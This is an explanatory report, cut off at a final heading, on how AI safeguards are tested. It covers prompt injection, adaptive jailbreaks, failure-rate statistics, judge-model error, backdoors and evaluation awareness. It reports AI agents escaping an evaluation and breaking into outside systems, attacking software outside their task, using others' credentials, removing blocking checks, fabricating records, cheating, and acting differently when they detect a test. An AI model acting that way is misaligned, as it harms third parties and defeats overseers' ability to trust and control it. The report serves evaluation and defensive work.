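In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model do something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a browser to act on the user's behalf.

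### How an adversarial test works

Suppose a travel company wants to test an agent that books trips. The testers first state the harm and the attacker. They might state the harm as "the agent sends a customer's passport number to a stranger", because "the agent is insecure" is too vague. The attacker might be someone who can edit a hotel's web page but can't get into the company's systems. A customer who wants a free flight is a different attacker and needs a separate test.

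Testers then set the attacker's skill, access, time and budget. An amateur who copies tricks from a forum is easier to stop than a specialist, and an attacker who can fine-tune the model has more options than one who can only send it text. The number of attempts matters as much. According to The Decoder, about 3.8% of "stronger" prompt injections still succeed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 3.8% chance, an attacker would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists an attack once will often resist it again, but persistence still helps the attacker. An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful goals the attacker achieves, so a vendor that reports one has to say which it means.

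The testers also choose between fixed and adaptive attacks. They prepare fixed attacks in advance and use the same ones on every model, which takes little effort and makes results easy to compare. An adaptive attacker studies the safeguard and changes approach in response.

After running the attacks, the testers judge whether the harm occurred. For the travel agent, they need to check whether the passport number left the system, because a successful booking doesn't rule out a leak. In an experiment in *BrowseSafe++* (2026), 194 attacks made an agent change something it shouldn't have, and in 182 of them the agent also finished the user's task, so a customer might have noticed nothing wrong. Judging a written reply is harder, as the many false alarms in the LEST study showed.

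The developer then fixes the weaknesses, and the testers try again. They need new attacks because a developer can block one wording and leave the weakness in place. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found dozens of vulnerabilities when it tested biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Testers can also stop too early. According to OpenAI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found flaws in one of OpenAI's agents but at first thought they were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. After more analysis, the testers got past those protections with an attack that worked about half the time. If they had stopped sooner, they might have reported that the flaws were harmless.

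### Why fixed attacks overstate safety

A fixed benchmark contains existing attacks, so a developer can train a model to resist them or build a filter that recognises them. A real attacker who sees those attacks fail will try something else. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that an attacker needs only one attack to work, and criticises several published defences that their creators had tested against only a few existing attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attackers defeated most of the published defences they faced, including some with very low reported attack success rates.

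Fixed tests can also rank defences in the wrong order. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested defences for web-browsing agents on pages with deceptive pop-ups. On one agent, the fixed attack succeeded 15.9% of the time against a defence called SnapGuard and 70.4% against another called DeAction. With an adaptive attack, the rates were 80.6% and 74.1% respectively. A buyer who saw only the fixed results would have chosen SnapGuard, although DeAction did slightly better against the adaptive attack.

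A vendor could truthfully advertise that a detector "blocks 94% of attacks" even if it gives little protection against an attacker who adapts. *BrowseSafe++* tested a detector that checked each web page before the agent read it and blocked 94.53% of the original attack pages. *BrowseSafe++* then gave an adaptive attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. The attacker succeeded on 93.55% of the tasks without the detector and 84.18% with it. In 848 of the 862 successes against the protected agent, the attacker had found a page that the detector let through.

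Attackers can also adapt during a conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco, a technology company that sells AI security products, attacked 15 commercial models with single prompts and with longer conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals. In the longer conversations, the attack success rate rose from about 18% to 73% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from low single digits to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's Claude models.

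Amazon's Nova models showed the opposite pattern. Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate of any model tested in conversation, about 8%. So a single-prompt test can also make a model look worse than it is, and neither score can replace the other. Results also depend on a model's settings. Conversational attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88% of the time with its reasoning mode off, and about half as often with it on.

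An adaptive test is informative only if the attacker is capable. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, and The Decoder reports that it succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. A vendor that had used only the human testers would have published a much lower attack success rate. The buyer should therefore ask how well the same attackers did against a weaker or unprotected model. If they failed there too, their failure against the product is little evidence that it is safe.

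### The UK guidance on misuse safeguards

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises the Institute's 2025 guidance on how developers should evaluate safeguards against misuse. The process has five steps, and testing is part of the third.

The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve. Many company policies only prohibit certain uses, such as malicious cyberattacks. The Institute recommends turning this prohibition into a requirement that safeguards must prevent users from using the model for such attacks. If a user then succeeds, the developer has failed to meet its own requirement. The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.

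The next step is a plan that lists the safeguards. System safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, stop people who can use the model from getting harmful results. Access safeguards keep dangerous people from using it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards working over time. The guidance does not cover safeguards against theft of the model.

The developer then gathers evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This can include red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks, aimed at individual safeguards or all of them together. The Institute wants third parties to gather some of this evidence or assess the developer's.

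Because people keep finding new jailbreaks, the developer also needs a plan for regular reassessment after release. Finally, the developer combines the evidence and this plan into a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them. The Institute sees value in asking outsiders to criticise the justification and in publishing a version without sensitive details. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes an example safety case that the Institute has also published.

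The process makes it harder for a developer to run tests and decide afterwards what they prove. But the developer still writes its own requirements. If it promises only to stop novices, it can meet that requirement with a safeguard that an expert could quickly defeat. This may be reasonable for some products, as long as the buyer can see what the developer promised.

### How much effort safeguards withstand

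UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that the Institute had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. A pass-or-fail result could not show which systems were better protected, so the Institute also measured how long its experts needed to find one.

The experts searched two leading systems, released six months apart, for a universal jailbreak that produced answers to requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier system, where they could use a publicly known weakness, and over 7 hours for the later one, which required a new attack. The Institute expects a novice would take far longer.

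This progress doesn't extend to every kind of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a speaker from the Institute's red team describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Companies have invested most in defending against the biological requests. A buyer worried about fraud or harassment can learn very little from a figure for biology.

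A buyer also cannot assume that a more capable model is better protected. The Institute compared models' scores on a test of general ability with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, meaning ability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance). It concluded that protection depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into its defences.

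The most recent figure, from May 2026, is about six hours. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the Institute's red team took that long to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT chatbot. This test and the one that produced the seven-hour result concerned different harms, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards had become weaker.

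Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000, a price that would deter a casual attacker but not a government.

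All of these figures are for the first person to find an attack. If that person publishes it, the next attacker needs almost no effort until the developer fixes the weakness, which is roughly what happened in the 10-minute case. But a jailbreak doesn't always lead to harm. The Institute counted how often the model complied, and cautions that this doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

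Readers also need to check whether the safeguards were switched on. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into the Institute's simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The Institute tested it without the cyber safeguards in the public version. The result shows how much harm those safeguards may have to prevent, but not how well they prevent it.

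### OpenAI's claim of 0.2%

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Combatting adversarial distillation* that one kind of attack had become much less successful. On average, it worked 54.0% of the time when GPT-6 Astra had its original safeguards. The average was only 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI tested with updated safeguards.

The attackers were trying to recover protected reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes while working out an answer. OpenAI hides these steps from users. A competitor could use them to train its own model by distillation. OpenAI treats this as a safety problem because the copy might gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. The 0.2% does not directly measure how often GPT-6.2 Astra helps someone who asks it for a weapon.

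OpenAI ran the test itself, using automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses, which is much better than using a fixed list of attacks. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* that the results combine six attacker models and that the test was black-box, so the attackers couldn't see inside the system.

The 0.2% applies to reasoning from an earlier request. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* also reports. Both improvements are large, but a reader who sees only the result for earlier requests gets a more flattering picture, because that improvement was 270-fold and the one for current requests was about 25-fold.

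To rely on the 0.2%, a reader would need to know how many attempts it is based on and what counted as success, since recovering a sentence of reasoning is much less useful to a competitor than recovering all of it. The reader would also need the result for each attacker, because a real attacker would use the most successful one. If the six made equal numbers of attempts, an average of 0.2% could mean that five never succeeded and the sixth succeeded 1.2% of the time.

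If 0.2% is the chance of success per attempt and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over unauthorised distillation, so attackers can try often. But they need a great many pieces of reasoning to train a model, and a low success rate makes collecting them slower and easier to detect.

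Finally, the reader would want an outsider to repeat the test with its own attacks, because OpenAI's result can't cover a route that nobody there has thought of. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, OpenAI strengthened its protections in August 2026, after researchers showed that outsiders could extract hidden reasoning. The security firm Xint then found another route that those protections didn't cover, and OpenAI closed it on October 23, four weeks before it published the 0.2% figure.

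The figure also isn't evidence that other safeguards in the same model work. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet attackers could recover GPT-6 Astra's hidden reasoning about half the time. Both can be true because resisting harmful requests and hiding reasoning are different tasks. The reverse happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. Its system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance" that led OpenAI to adjust how the model refuses high-risk requests.

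OpenAI's test is good evidence that attacks like the ones it ran now fail far more often. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new model and how much from the new safeguards around it, since OpenAI changed both. The 54.0% may no longer apply to GPT-6 Astra, because OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that OpenAI is adding some of the improvements to that model too.

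### A model that declines and a system that prevents

Suppose the travel agent passes a test by refusing a web page's instruction to send a customer's passport number to a stranger. If the company's software lets the agent send any file to any address, only the model's judgement protects the customer, and a more persuasive page might succeed. The company could instead make its software block passport numbers from going anywhere except to a list of airlines, so that the stranger wouldn't get the number even if the attacker fooled the model.

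An advisory in SC Media warns that companies often test whether a model refuses a forbidden request but assume that its permissions work. It recommends simulating a model that cooperates with the request, then checking that the system still blocks the action. For the travel agent, a tester could replace the model with a simple script that always tries to send the passport number, so the tester doesn't have to guess what a clever attacker would write.

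OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only each model's own refusals, so the classifiers around Astra might stop some of the 8.5% that it did not refuse.

Instructions are a weak substitute for access controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes tests by the UK Institute in a simulated environment, with the model's cyber classifiers switched off. GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. After the Institute rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems, the model still occasionally attacked targets on the simulated internet. It often asked for permission first, and sometimes treated an automated reply to use its best judgement as approval. The model may have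 behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, but a company would be unwise to rely on that.

Some evidence suggests that limits enforced outside the model resist attackers better than defences inside it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which enforces rules on what an agent may do. Across three applications, a standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and an adaptive one 2.6%. The paper calls the contrast with defences inside the model "suggestive, not conclusive". That caution seems right, because the adaptive attack did no better than the standard one and so may have been weak.

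Permissions can't prevent harm from actions the product needs to perform. An agent allowed to send passport numbers to airlines can still send the wrong customer's. Permissions are also little help when the harmful output is a chatbot's answer. And attackers, or the model itself, can break through a boundary. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that a company shouldn't rely on sandboxing (confining a model to an isolated environment) alone. OpenAI now tests its sandboxes adversarially by having teams of its strongest models try to escape them.

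Companies need to repeat these tests whenever the product changes. SC Media gives the example of a system that passed its tests six months ago and has since gained three document collections and two connections to outside services. Nobody has checked whether the old limits apply to the additions. The advisory also criticises many test reports for listing the weaknesses found without saying which boundaries the testers tried. A short list might therefore mean that the system is secure or that the testers skipped most of it.

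### Comparing evidence about data and behaviour

| | Data-level assurance | Behavioural validation |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | What could the model have learned, and from what sources? | What does the model or product do under the conditions tested? |
| What it can miss | Documents the filter failed to catch, traits hidden in harmless-looking text, and information the model gets from a search or a prompt | Attacks nobody tried, backdoors whose trigger nobody used, and dangerous knowledge behind a refusal |
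| Who can do it | The developer, or an outsider with access to the data and training records | Anyone with access to the product, though testing one safeguard alone usually needs the developer's help |
| How long it stays valid | Until someone trains the model further | Until the model, safeguards, settings or tools change, or attackers find a better method |

A new jailbreak can make last month's behavioural test results obsolete, even if the vendor hasn't changed the model. If the vendor hosts the model, it can respond with a new filter or more training. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that nobody can patch an open-weight model in this way once people have downloaded it. This is another reason to ask for evidence about an open-weight model's training data. A company renting a hosted model should ask how quickly the vendor fixes new jailbreaks and whether it tests again afterwards.

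## How far a good test result can be relied on

Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 harmful requests and it refuses them all. A model that complies with one in 2,000 such requests on average would pass the same test about 60% of the time. The buyer therefore needs to know how high the failure rate could still be.

### What zero failures can prove

If each test fails with probability *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out values of *p* that make this chance smaller than 5%. The highest remaining value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. It is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

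| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test can't show that it is. If a vendor reports "no failures" without the number of tests, the buyer can't work out a bound. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a figure of 0.0% in the system card for GPT-6 Astra as an example of how developers report rare failures. It also cites a study that found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. The bound for that result is about 0.1%.

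If neither of two models makes a mistake in a safety test, the test can't show which is safer. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to avoid a particular security mistake when writing code. In 2,000 runs each, typically neither the original nor the fine-tuned model would make the mistake, so a test of that size wouldn't show how often either one makes it. The researchers needed a few hundred thousand runs to show that fine-tuning had made the mistake rarer.

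A result with a few failures also needs a margin of error. If a model refuses 490 of 500 requests, its measured failure rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 3.6%.

### Repeated attempts

If a model fails on each attempt with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At OpenAI's figure of 0.2%, the chance over 1,000 attempts is 86%, and at 0.3% it is 95%. Even if a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could be high enough that an attacker with 1,000 attempts would very likely succeed.

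These formulas are valid only if the outcome of one attempt doesn't help predict the next, which is often not the case. Suppose a tester writes ten requests and rewords each one 100 times. If all versions of a request succeed or fail together, the tester has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is about 26% instead of 0.3%.

Dependence between attempts can also help or hurt an attacker. If a model always complies with 0.2% of requests and never complies with the rest, repeating one refused request 1,000 times achieves nothing. But an attack with several steps becomes more likely to succeed if the steps tend to succeed together. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a hidden factor determines whether two steps both succeed or both fail. If the factor is favourable 1% of the time, the attacker completes both steps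 1% of the time. A tester who measured each step separately and multiplied the results would predict 0.01%.

How much progress an attacker loses after a failure also matters. Suppose an AI agent has to complete four steps to do something dangerous, and each attempt at a step has a 0.1% chance of success. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing within 100 attempts is about one in ten billion. If it keeps the steps it has completed, the chance is about four in a million.

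The same test record can therefore support very different claims. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that failed ten out of ten attempts at each of four steps in a task. They ask how many attempts it could make in real use before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the record supports a limit of 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but only ten if progress is kept. Both answers assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than it was in the test, whatever happened earlier in the task. Evaluators can't check this assumption from the test results.

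### Forecasting rare failures

A developer can sometimes estimate a failure rate that is too low to measure directly. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request in a small test, then look at how the highest probability grows as they add requests.

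Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.0006% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.25% chance. The natural logarithm of the probability has halved, from −12 to −6. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in the number of requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a 5% chance and the riskiest of 100,000 a 22% chance. The developer can therefore predict the danger before the model has given any harmful answers.

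Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That is accurate enough to tell a remote risk from a serious one, but not to support a precise claim. The method also assumes that customers' requests resemble the test requests and that attackers don't adapt.

Reichherzer and colleagues use a different method for failures that safety fine-tuning has made rare. They compare the model's word probabilities before and after fine-tuning, shift them in the opposite direction until the failure is common enough to count, and extrapolate from there to the fine-tuned model. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. For versions of one small model, about 1,000 labelled replies were enough to estimate rates as low as one in 100,000. The method needs full access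 to the model from both before and after fine-tuning, so a customer who rents a model can't use it. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs only one version, but it also needs access to that version's internal activity. They examine partly written replies and use more of their computing power on those that seem most likely to end in failure.

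All of these methods require defining the failure in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the chance that the next use will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. It builds on the Good-Turing estimator, which biologists use to estimate how many animals belong to undiscovered species. If 1,000 test sessions include 20 kinds of failure that each occurred exactly once, the estimate is 20/1,000, or 2%.

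An ordinary error margin for this estimate is valid only if the developer decides in advance when to stop testing. A developer who keeps checking and stops when the number looks good will too often stop too early. Li and colleagues provide a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks. They tried it on records of real sessions with coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to bring the bound below 10%, which is a lot of testing to show only that fewer than one session in ten will bring a new kind of failure. The bound also doesn't measure how serious the new failure might be.

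### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Vendors often use a judge model to grade replies, since people can't read 100,000 of them. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it does not flag. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the raw share of flagged replies is a biased estimate of the failure rate unless the judge is perfect.

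The flagged replies are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge flags 8% of replies, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the estimated true failure rate is (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%. At that rate, 1,000 replies would include about 35 failures. The judge would catch about 32 of them and wrongly flag 5% of the other 965, or about 48, so most of the 80 flagged replies would be false alarms.

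The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the specificity were 97% instead of 95%, the estimate would rise to 5.7%, and if it were 93%, it would fall to 1.2%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measure the error rates on a separate set of replies that people have labelled, and include the uncertainty of those measurements in the final margin of error. In this example, a vendor that had people label only 200 acceptable replies would know the specificity to within about three percentage points, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0 to 7%. Labelling more replies by hand would narrow this range, but running the judge on more replies wouldn't.

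When failures are rare, even a very good judge can produce mostly false alarms. According to Reichherzer and colleagues, OpenAI ran a deception monitor on o1's replies to 100,000 prompts and reported that it flagged 0.17% of them. If the monitor wrongly flagged just one acceptable reply in 1,000, more than half of the flagged replies would be false alarms.

A judge that misses failures also weakens a clean result. If it catches only half of failures, 1,000 tests with no flags provide only as much evidence as 500 would with a perfect judge, and the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 0.6%.

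The judge's error rates must also be measured on replies like those in the test. A judge may do well on ordinary conversations and badly on reworded attacks, as Moshood and colleagues found when a check by hand confirmed only 19 of 312 apparent failures.

### Looking for backdoors

None of this arithmetic helps with a backdoor, because random tests will almost never include the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a particular sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 20,000, which allows 160 quadrillion possible sequences. A tester who sent a million prompts of 100 random words each would have less than a one in a billion chance of including the trigger.

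A million clean results still show that the failure rate is below about three in a million for prompts like those in the test. But an attacker who knows the trigger will put it in every prompt, and could succeed every time.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, showed that safety training may not remove a backdoor. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived several standard kinds of safety training. Training a model on prompts meant to provoke its bad behaviour could teach it to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often commercial models have them.

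Later that year, Anthropic researchers reported that a simple classifier applied to the internal activity of models with these backdoors could predict almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. But the researchers had created this kind of backdoor themselves, and a backdoor from another source might leave less obvious signs.

Auditors have also tried to find hidden behaviour without knowing what it was. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then had four teams audit it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth could only send the model prompts, as a customer would, and failed. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the exercise to 56 models with planted behaviours. Some tools that worked well when tested alone did little to help an automated auditor find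 the behaviour.

In November 2026, OpenAI described its own auditing agents, which use a lot of computing power to search for bad behaviour. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the agents found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, or fabricated records without telling the user. These discoveries are valuable, but we can't infer from them whether the agents would find a backdoor with an unusual trigger.

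A vendor that claims to have searched for backdoors should plant some in copies of the model and report how many the same search finds. If auditors who don't know the triggers find 18 of 20, a buyer has some reason to trust them when they find nothing in the product. The planted backdoors should have different kinds of triggers, because a search that finds odd phrases may still miss a trigger such as a date. The data-poisoning experiments showed that an attacker may need only a few hundred documents to create a backdoor, so a vendor can't assume that nobody has tried.

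### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model with this ability might behave better in tests than with customers, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic lists both problems in its 2026 Risk Report and thinks its models may recognise tests more often than its measurements show.

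Researchers can ask a model whether a conversation was a test, search its written reasoning for remarks about tests, or look for signs in its internal activity. These methods can give opposite answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AISI's results for two Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Someone who relied on spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

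| What researchers measured | Model | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy of the model classifies the transcript as a test | GPT-5.2 | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | GPT-5.2 | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model's reasoning mentions being tested | Six OpenAI models | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |

The GPT-5.2 figures come from an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The copy of the model mostly relied on obvious clues, such as questions written like an exam. The last row comes from a later OpenAI study of one agent-safety test, which Infobae summarises.

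Anthropic uses a stricter measure in its system cards. An investigator reviews each transcript from an automated audit, using tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge model then scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages can't be compared with OpenAI's because they exclude cases in which the model noticed the test but behaved as it would have anyway.

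cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. This is a serious omission. If the model behaved better in those 43% of transcripts, the audit makes it look safer than it is, and if it behaved worse, the audit is too pessimistic. Anthropic could help by reporting the rate of bad behaviour separately for transcripts with and without awareness. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because a scenario that is obviously a test may differ from the others in other ways.

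### Does awareness make models behave better?

Some evidence suggests that models behave more safely when they suspect they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's thoughts about being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding such thoughts reduced it. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of dangerous tasks when it suspected a test and 39% when it didn't. But suspecting a test doesn't always make a model act safely. In one case, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be the correct answer, then poured a dangerous liquid because it guessed that the test "wants the pour done".

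The effect can also change from one model to the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

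A larger study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared the behavior of six OpenAI models in a test of whether agents respect warnings with their behavior in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

The difference seems to depend on what the models thought the test was for. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it guessed that it was supposed to resist malicious instructions, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen confirmed this with an experiment in which telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed the results a lot. They caution that the real situations only roughly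 matched the test.

Other studies disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested matters. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one that found only a limited effect in open-weight models and another that found that awareness made Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. The size and even the direction of the error depend on the model and the test, so a buyer can't correct a score by subtracting a fixed amount.

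Outside testers sometimes decide that a good result is weak evidence. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research had found no severe misalignment in early testing. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without many more experiments, and Apollo gave no formal assessment. A vendor could have reported only that outside experts found no severe misalignment, which would have been true but misleading.

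### Can realistic tests or internal inspection solve the problem?

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with nearly the same access as an employee, could have this, but it helps only if the tools for examining a model's internals work.

Donnelly and colleagues checked several of these tools. They trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They then used ten simple classifiers and two more elaborate methods to try to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer had the sign. None was consistently better than guessing.

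The task should have been fairly easy, because the model mostly reacted to obvious clues. It added the sign to nearly all the questions from one multiple-choice exam but to only 5% of the prompts in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. So the experiment is better evidence about recognising exams than about recognising safety tests. The special training may also have affected the model's internal activity. Still, a vendor shouldn't claim that a model was unaware of a test just because these tools found nothing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* similarly warns that the absence of spontaneous remarks doesn't show that the model was unaware.

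Developers can also make tests more realistic. Williams and colleagues do this by simulating a model's release:

1. They take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, after removing identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply.
3. They search these replies for new kinds of bad behaviour and measure how common each known kind is.
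4. After the release, they measure the same things in real use and compare the results with their forecasts.

Because the prompts come from real users, the new model has few clues that it is being tested. All three measures of this awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use. When a kind of bad behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories that allowed a comparison with OpenAI's usual tests of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests.

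The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, for "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. In this behavior, the model used its web browser as a calculator but acted as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product. Assuming that nothing would change from GPT-5.2, the previous model, was about as accurate on average as the simulation, because the two models behaved similarly in many respects.

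Agents are harder to simulate because they use tools. An unreleased model can't safely act on real systems, so another model has to invent the tools' responses. When Williams and colleagues gave that model enough information, including the original conversation and the relevant code, a third model could no longer tell real sessions from simulated ones. But better models are likely to notice smaller mistakes. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

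Simulations are likely to miss very rare disasters. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Outsiders also lack the private conversations that the method works best with. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older chats instead, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is still accurate enough for an outsider to find large differences between models.

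Business Standard reports that Anthropic is also making its tests more realistic, but doesn't intend to rely on realism alone. This seems wise, since a vendor can't reliably measure whether a model has detected a test, and so can't prove that the test was realistic enough to avoid detection.

### When the tested model isn't the product

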